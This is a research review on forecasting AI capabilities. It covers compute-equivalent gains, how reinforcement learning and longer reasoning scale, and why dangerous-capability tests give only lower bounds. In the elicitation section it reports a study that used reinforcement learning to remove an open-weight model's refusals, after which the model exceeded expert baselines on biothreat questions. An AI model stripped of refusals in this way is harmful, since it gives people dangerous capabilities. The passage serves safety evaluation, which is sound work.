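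Some of the estimates are very large. InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, has a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions. To get this figure, Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of 30 from training on human examples by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning. But the score was how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the reinforcement learning trained the model to improve, and the model showed no gain on many other language benchmarks. For Minerva with majority voting, where the system submits the most common of many answers, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

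Smaller extrapolations are also unreliable. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points above ReAct, an older scaffold, which gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the gap between the two GPT models had been 20 points, the CEG would have been about 90.

The estimate for chain of thought fell sharply when Davidson and colleagues checked it. The largest PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than it should have been for its compute, and easier for a smaller enhanced model to beat. With later models that probably balanced size and text better, they found CEGs of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Most of these tests were also less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop. On the eighth test, the larger plain model scored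 below the smaller one, so the calculated CEG of 0.05 was meaningless and does not show that chain of thought did harm.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the collection is informative. Averaging the estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the highest CEG when a benchmark had several. The range of 5 to 20 is best read as the gain from a good enhancement on a task that suits it.

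### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same method to reasoning, the largest enhancement since 2023. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models. For each reasoning model, it used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce the same score, then divided that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was built from. Epoch compared GPT-4o against o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3. It also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

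On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting had a CEG of about 9. Across GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred around 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. Heim and Koessler had thought enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. That view is consistent with a gain of 10 but harder to reconcile with a gain of 100.

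Epoch had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. It considered pairing GPT-4o with o3 especially speculative, because OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead. For the Claude pairing, it relied on Anthropic, which described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gain also depends strongly on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. Epoch suspects the gains are largest where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, though it says this is hard to predict.

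Epoch estimates that training and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain for Claude. This probably overstates training's share a little. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer reasoning.

The total may also be too low because later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, and the curve is fitted as if compute alone produced the improvement. The curve therefore overstates how much additional pretraining compute raises scores, and understates how much would be needed to match a reasoning model's score.

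### Why gains do not multiply

A tool worth 5 times the compute and a scaffold worth 10 times are together worth 50 times only if each helps as much with the other in place as it does alone. But enhancements often fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 40 problems out of 100, 20 of them because of arithmetic slips. A calculator corrects those 20, and majority voting alone corrects 15 of the same 20, so using both still corrects only 20.

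*Thomson* (2026), which describes further post-training of the open model Qwen3.5-397B, gives an example of two gains that overlap. Combining four answers into one raised the original model's average score by 6.1 points, from 65.1 to 71.2. Post-training raised it to 71.9 with a single answer. If the two gains had been independent, using both would have given 78.0, but the actual score was 73.9. On a benchmark where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is the same as multiplying compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), so multiplying the two CEGs would considerably overstate the combined gain.

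Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several methods would be well below the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) have since measured the shortfall for pretraining methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They switched individual improvements to a small language model on and off, then tested them together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9.

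Combining post-training methods can multiply the compute used at inference even when it doesn't multiply the gains. If someone ran LATS 100 times on each problem and had a verifier rate the results, this would take thousands of times as much compute as generating a single plain answer.

### Stronger models can gain less or more

A gain measured on one model may not carry over to its successor, because the stronger model may already do unprompted what the enhancement adds. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows how this distorts measurements of chain of thought. Researchers measure the benefit of a chain of thought against a direct answer, but a model told to give only its result may write out its reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues found that only 4 of 20 published comparisons prevented this, so they added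 a forced answer, in which they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off a few words later.

The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off. When asked for only the answer to competition mathematics problems, it still wrote a long reply 79% of the time. Chain of thought improved accuracy by 2.7 points over these requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. At Epoch's slope for MATH Level 5, those gains correspond to CEGs of roughly 1.4 and 9. The stronger model still benefited from reasoning, but the requested-answer baseline already included most of that benefit. Measured against forced answers, more capable models gained more from chain of thought.

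Teams of agents show a more genuine decline. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and computing budget. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task, adding agents tended to make the result worse, because the agents used part of the fixed budget to message each other. The type of task mattered at least as much. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent in financial analysis, but up to 70% worse in planning that had to proceed in strict order. The 45% figure is a tendency rather than a dependable cut-off, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

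Other enhancements only work on strong models. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn their tools. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in experiments with very small models, the best split of the total budget gave reinforcement learning a larger share as the budget grew. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining. Switching from an older design to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute at one level of loss and 29 times as much at a lower level.

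When a gain changes with scale, its definition becomes ambiguous. It could mean how much more compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced model's score, or how much less the enhanced model could use to match the plain model's score, and the two answers will differ. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function of compute instead of a single number. A forecaster who applies a 2023 multiplier to a 2026 model assumes that the CEG does not change with compute.

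### An attempt to forecast future enhancements

In March 2024, in work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to project the total gain from all enhancements. They considered a model whose weights have been published or stolen, so that its owner can no longer withdraw it and other people can keep adding new enhancements.

They first reduced each CEG to reflect an "average task". For example, they gave WebGPT, a model with a web browser, a CEG of 20 for answering questions, but judged that this kind of task made up two-fifths of what mattered, so they used 8. To account for overlap between gains, they raised each new gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it into the running total. Toolformer had an adjusted CEG of 7 but resembled earlier tools, so they gave it an exponent of 0.3, which raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3,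 or about 16.

They combined the five kinds of enhancement in the same spirit, counting the largest in full and shrinking the exponent by a factor of 0.6 for each one after it:

Total CEG = C0 × C1^0.6 × C2^0.36 × C3^0.216 × C4^0.13

By late 2023 the totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together would give about 860 million, but the formula gives about 45,000.

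The total grew about tenfold a year, faster than the fourfold growth in training compute. Changing the constant from 0.6 to other values they considered defensible gave rates from 4-fold to 40-fold a year. They chose the constant by judgement, based partly on one case in which LATS and ReAct together seemed to achieve slightly more than the product of their separate gains. That case is doubtful because the two gains may never have been separate. Davidson and colleagues had obtained the same figure of 400 for LATS by comparing it with ReAct.

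The forecast is also hard to reconcile with a limit that Lifland and colleagues propose. They argue that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the gain there must be less than 10,000. Their total for the average task is already higher than that. They ask readers not to take the growth rate too seriously and call for experiments that add enhancements to one fixed base model. For long-range forecasts, they recommend tracking raw performance instead of CEG.

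### Scores that no amount of pretraining reaches

The formula works only if the curve for plain models reaches the score s at some amount of training compute. If plain models level off at 30% however much compute they get, and a tool raises one of them to 50%, the CEG is undefined, or can be treated as infinite. The same problem arises on tasks where larger models do worse.

Scaffolds often cause this problem because they let a model do things that text prediction alone can't. A model without internet access can't book a flight, however long it is pretrained. Lifland and colleagues wrote that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would probably still lose to GPT-4 on tasks that require acting online if only GPT-4 had internet access. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many scaffolds, and suggested comparing one scaffold with another on the same task.

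Even when the curve does reach the score, a very large CEG may correspond to a model that nobody could build. Epoch observes that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Developers could add synthetic text, but that would probably change the curve.

The bug-finding model found a flaw in 10% of attempts, and in 60% once it had a debugger and an afternoon to work. To report that gain as a CEG, a tester would need to know how much pretraining would bring a model without a debugger to 60%. Nobody has measured this, and the success rate without a debugger may level off before it reaches 60%, so the change from 10% to 60% is the more useful number to report.

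## How gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

When post-training greatly improves a model, a forecaster needs to know whether to expect another jump of the same size. Reinforcement learning produced the largest jumps after 2024, but it faces two limits. Each training run yields smaller gains as the model nears a ceiling, and developers can multiply the compute for these runs very quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. The very fast growth of 2024 and 2025 could therefore happen only once, though slower growth can continue.

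### How attempts and a checker improve a model

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks repeats a cycle. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version in which the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A checker scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score, then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. The adjusted model then tries the next problems.

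Suppose the bug-finding model crashes the image program in 4 of 16 attempts. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as -0.25. If the four successes all began with a search for unchecked copying, the training update will make the model begin that way more often. The score doesn't show which step mattered, so the update also strengthens any useless habit the four successes shared.

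If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore needs problems the model solves only some of the time, and developers have to find harder ones as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning an attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce a single pass or fail. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

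### Two gains with different costs

Reinforcement learning raises scores in two ways. The model gives better answers at the same length because it uses fewer tokens on approaches that fail. It also learns to make good use of much longer reasoning, for example by checking a result or starting again after a mistake. The second gain costs more to use because each answer requires extra tokens.

Ord separated the gain at a fixed reasoning length from the gain due to longer reasoning, using Epoch's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably share a base model. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths. The older model's distance below that line is the gain at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from the newer model reasoning for longer, with up to 30 times as many tokens.

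| Benchmark | Points gained at the same length | Points gained from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

On these figures, better answers at a fixed length account for 8% to 37% of the gain. Epoch credited half the gain to training. Ord's estimate is lower because his method adjusts for the newer model's longer ordinary answers. However, it covers only one pair of models, and Ord had to guess that they share a base model.

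Ord then estimated how fast each gain grows, mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase adds about 30 points through inference and about 16 through training. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

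A later OpenAI chart supports the training rate. From early versions of o1 to o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's score. On Ord's figures, multiplying reinforcement learning by k improves performance about as much as multiplying inference by the square root of k.

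His comparison with pretraining is shakier. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two older estimates, one from experiments with board games, suggest that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases, or 1,000,000 times the compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would take as much electricity as the whole world uses in five years.

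### Objections to Ord's rates

Readers of the essay objected that more inference can't always replace training. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as its earliest versions. If the exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference held everywhere, those early versions could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long, which seems very unlikely. A model without reinforcement learning soon stops benefiting from extra tokens, and the training raises the level at which that happens. Ord agreed that training unlocks longer reasoning and said this was his point, because the developer pays for the training once, while users pay for the longer reasoning every time. He accepted that his line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than he had intended.

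Another reader pointed out a gap in the explanation, which Ord conceded. If the only difference were that reinforcement learning extracts 10,000 times less information per operation, the curve would shift sideways but keep its slope. The reader suggested that attempts growing longer during training might be part of the cause. Ord agreed, noting that in DeepSeek's training of R1, the length of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training rounds, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds. If scores depend on the logarithm of the number of rounds, this halves the slope. A developer could recover some of the lost slope by limiting the length of attempts.

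The same reader guessed that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate is at least a hundred times higher, which suggests that no one outside the companies can estimate this number reliably.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the slopes come from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord had by then found a version with numbers, and it confirmed the 100-fold range. Epoch's other doubt, that better algorithms can change the slope, is harder to answer. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, their best method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common older method. Doubling the slope of o1's training chart would make reinforcement learning as effective as inference. Those experiments used much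 less compute than o1, but OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it still cost little.

Epoch agrees with Ord that new abilities often require expensive inference at first, but disagrees about how long they stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate.

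Epoch AI estimates that, across tasks, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in other work. High inference costs limit who can use a new dangerous capability at first, perhaps to governments and well-funded criminals, and Epoch's rate can be used to estimate how soon others could afford it.

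Ord's broader conclusion was that inference is the main form of compute scaling left, but he assumed that pretraining had stalled. Raschka reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled. However, some of the 2026 improvement came from better methods at modest compute, so the figures don't refute Ord's narrower claim about how much models gain from extra compute.

### How a training run levels off

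Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to reinforcement learning runs:

R(C) = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after the run has used compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

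Suppose a run starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, a B of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The model scores about 25% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000, 75% after 100,000 and 79% after a million. A forecaster with only the first three results would see a gain of about 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute and predict almost 100% after a million GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the study. They trained mostly on mathematics problems and tested each model on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. In the largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted scores well up to 45,000. From three repeat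 runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling at about two percentage points.

The ceiling is specific to a particular model, method and set of problems. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts slowed the run at first but led to a higher ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A company can therefore use the curve to predict how its current run will end, but someone forecasting the whole field would also have to predict changes like these in models and methods.

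Work from 2026 broadly confirms the sigmoid curve but suggests it is less useful for long forecasts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the runs were extended to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the one trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning, which matter more for cyberattacks.

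*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* explains that the ceiling is hard to estimate early because the bend in the curve appears only after very long training. In most of its runs, the data were not enough to estimate a ceiling. The longest successful extrapolation is from outside language models, where *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger in two computer games. For language models, the published tests reach only two to three times the fitted compute, while o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

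Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to measure them by rating performance in Elo, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the best of ten independent attempts by an agent competes against a single attempt by the same agent, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one in favour of the group of ten. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, provided the system can recognise its best attempt. If an agent gains less than that from working ten times as long, ten fresh attempts would have been a better use of the compute.

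### The catch-up effect

Early reinforcement learning runs used so little compute that developers could multiply them while barely increasing the total. Suppose a model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for reinforcement learning, and the developer multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten at each step.

| Step | Reinforcement learning | Share of total | Total compute | Increase in total |
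|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1% | 101 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91% | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99% | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first two steps multiply reinforcement learning compute by 100 but less than double total training compute, while the third step alone makes the total 5.5 times as large. At step 2, moving all the pretraining compute to reinforcement learning would only double the compute for reinforcement learning, and would leave no base model to train.

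Once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Total training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. OpenAI released o3, which used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, only four months after o1. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points to a score, as on OpenAI's charts, progress from this source falls from 45 points a year to 9.

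A forecaster who extended the trend from o1 to o3 would have been wrong by a factor of five within about a year, even if each tenfold step had kept giving the same return. Better algorithms and better training problems could make up some of the difference.

### Whether the slowdown came in 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the compute used for reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year" and then grow only as fast as total compute, and that progress in reasoning models might slow as well. The prediction was based on an estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train R1 by reinforcement learning, when the largest training runs used more than 10^26. Reasoning training could therefore grow by a little over two orders of magnitude before it caught up.

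At least two developers have reached that point. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, so that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Scores still rose, most of all on hard tasks.

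There are no public figures for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ord guessed in November 2025 that they were close to parity but had not reached it. If Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models covers all training, the reinforcement learning runs for those models used at most about 170 times the compute estimated for R1. That would have left little room to keep growing tenfold every few months. The growth rate that Epoch expected afterwards still looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, though that spending covers more than training.

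Even the compute shares that companies disclose are hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 3.75% of pretraining compute, while Epoch AI estimates about 20% for R1. The share also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that spends half its GPU-hours on reinforcement learning spends only a third of its FLOP on it.

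The best ECI scores kept rising at a similar rate in 2026, without the predicted slowdown. This is weak evidence against the catch-up argument, because OpenAI's base models began improving much faster in the same months, which could have hidden a slowdown in gains from reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, in which case its period of fast gains would have ended later. Epoch's prediction about compute looks roughly right where it can be checked, but its prediction about progress remains untested.

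### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

How far such training can go also depends on whether it creates abilities or only brings out what pretraining left in the model. Researchers usually test this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 - (1 - p)^N

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

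*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models, given enough attempts, matched or beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training mainly sharpens patterns the base model already prefers. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining.

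Critics disputed this conclusion. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and reported that it found solution strategies that the base model could not find. Wen and colleagues showed that the comparison can change if one grades the reasoning as well as the final answer. Grading the reasoning matters because a base model with 1,024 guesses at a short numerical answer will sometimes be right by luck.

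Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that reinforcement learning most often raised a model's score on one attempt but lowered it on 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised a Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

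Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the model used before and after training. After training, it used fewer methods per question, averaging 2.7 instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model. That isn't strong evidence that the model learned new methods, since a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt will be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. They also proved, for a simplified model, that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often the model chooses strategies it already has.

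The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* come closer to an answer because the researchers could calculate the probability the model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones.

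The view that reinforcement learning brings out latent abilities and the view that it creates new ones conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step exploit right 30% of the time, so that it completes the exploit about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the exploit 35% of the time. The ability can be called latent because training added no new step. But nobody testing the base model would have found it, and it is new to someone who wants a working exploit.

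### What this means for forecasting from the base model

If reinforcement learning only brings out latent ability, a forecaster can predict what a model could do after training by sampling the base model heavily. For example, a tester might have it write 1,000 exploits and then run them all. Even one working exploit would suggest that training could make success common. Under the same assumption, pretraining loss would be the main number to watch. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's view that new and surprising capabilities emerge mainly through progress in compression, which loss measures.

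If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the base model's failures don't show what the trained model will be unable to do. Forecasters would have to track the reinforcement learning, including how much compute it uses and the problems used for training, and companies publish little about either. On BoxNet, the trained model solved some problems that its base model had failed 1,024 times, so the base model's failures can mislead forecasters even if the trained model used no new strategy.

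The most useful forecasting rule so far uses both stages. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derived this formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL - log C_ref)

R is the success rate after training, L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. This gain depends on the number of parameters N and especially on the number of pretraining tokens T. Pretraining loss predicted the order of the models' later scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 at the highest compute. The formula also covers models like GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal loss but different amounts of reinforcement learning.

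The chess models had at most a billion parameters. A similar pattern appeared in a language model of that size trained on mathematics. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss also led to better results from reinforcement learning in Cursor's much larger coding model. Nobody has shown publicly that the slope behaves the same way at the frontier. If it does, base models trained on more text will gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a rate measured on o1 or o3 would be too low for models built on the stronger base models of 2026.

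## Why a dangerous-capability test shows only a lower bound

A base model can fail a problem 1,024 times, and its trained version can still solve it. Tests of finished models for dangerous capabilities can miss abilities in a similar way. A model that finds a flaw in an image program and builds a working exploit clearly has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed in one set-up.

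A model may score zero on an exploit-writing test because it doesn't understand memory errors well enough. But it could also score zero because it refused to write the exploit, had no debugger, ran out of tokens shortly before it would have finished, or received only half of its instructions because of a formatting bug.

A formula makes the problem clearer:

A(B) = max S(e), over all set-ups e that cost no more than B

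S(e) is the model's success rate in set-up e, a particular combination of prompt, tools, fine-tuning, number of attempts and inference budget. A(B) is the highest S(e) that someone with resources B could achieve. A tester tries only a few set-ups, so the best result is a lower bound on A(B). More testing can narrow the difference between that result and A(B), called the elicitation gap, but can't show that it is zero, because there is always another set-up to try.

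Chance can hide an ability too. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing every attempt in a ten-attempt test. Yet someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability, because the model may have memorised the solution or a bug in the scoring may accept a wrong answer. The bound applies only to the task in the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network might still fail against a real one with people defending it.

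### An elicitation procedure, step by step

METR (2024) published guidelines for getting a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses its own checklist, which overlaps a good deal with METR's guidelines. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist.

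Testers first split the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the set-up, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. If they tuned a scaffold on the test tasks, it might work only on those tasks. AISI's checklist also includes a baseline, a pilot study and checks that answers have not leaked into the training data. Its researchers report techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

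Next, the testers remove refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, while its general abilities held up. The released model had scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After this training and further training on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline.

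The model then needs a scaffold. METR's minimum is a way to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to manage tasks too long to fit in its context window. Testers should try several scaffolds and keep the best, because a more elaborate one can perform worse. In another METR study, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's very simple one with the same model.

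Next, METR wants the model fine-tuned, at a minimum, to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The training can include related problems but not the solutions to the test.

The testers then raise the inference budget until scores level off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give a way to check this:

g = (score at the cap - score at half the cap) / log10(2)

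Here g is the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring at the current rate. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million, g is 1 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 3.3. The curve is still rising, so the tester has stopped too soon.

The last step is for someone to read the failed runs. METR sorts the causes into "spurious" failures, "real" failures and "tradeoffs". A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and an easy fix works on any task. For example, the model might wait for a human to approve its plan when no human is there, or submit an answer without checking it when most of its budget is left. In a real failure, the model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and nobody knows whether more work would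 help. In a tradeoff, an easy fix for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checks less, it will make more mistakes on other tasks.

METR advises testers to fix every spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Testers should work hard on real failures in the development set, but accept the ones that remain in the test set. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

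The capability estimate depends on which failures the testers label spurious. METR's rule of thumb is that a spurious failure is one that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct, and that recurs in the same direction. METR acknowledges that mislabelling real failures as spurious would overstate what a model can do. Counting an interrupted run as a success seems especially generous, since nobody knows what the model would have got wrong later in the task. Testers who want a low score are tempted to dismiss successes as luck or memorisation, so METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of a known solution.

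At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it. All this takes time that outside testers often don't have. When METR tested o1, it had only about ten days of access, too little to clear up the spurious failures, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

### What fine-tuning and scaffolds added

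METR (2024) made the first careful measurement by running several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that its developers had not used for tuning, including programming, server repair, research questions and a little hacking. In METR's simplest scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

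METR then put what it called nontrivial effort into improving the June version. It added better prompts and tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step while a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model that has already been competently fine-tuned.

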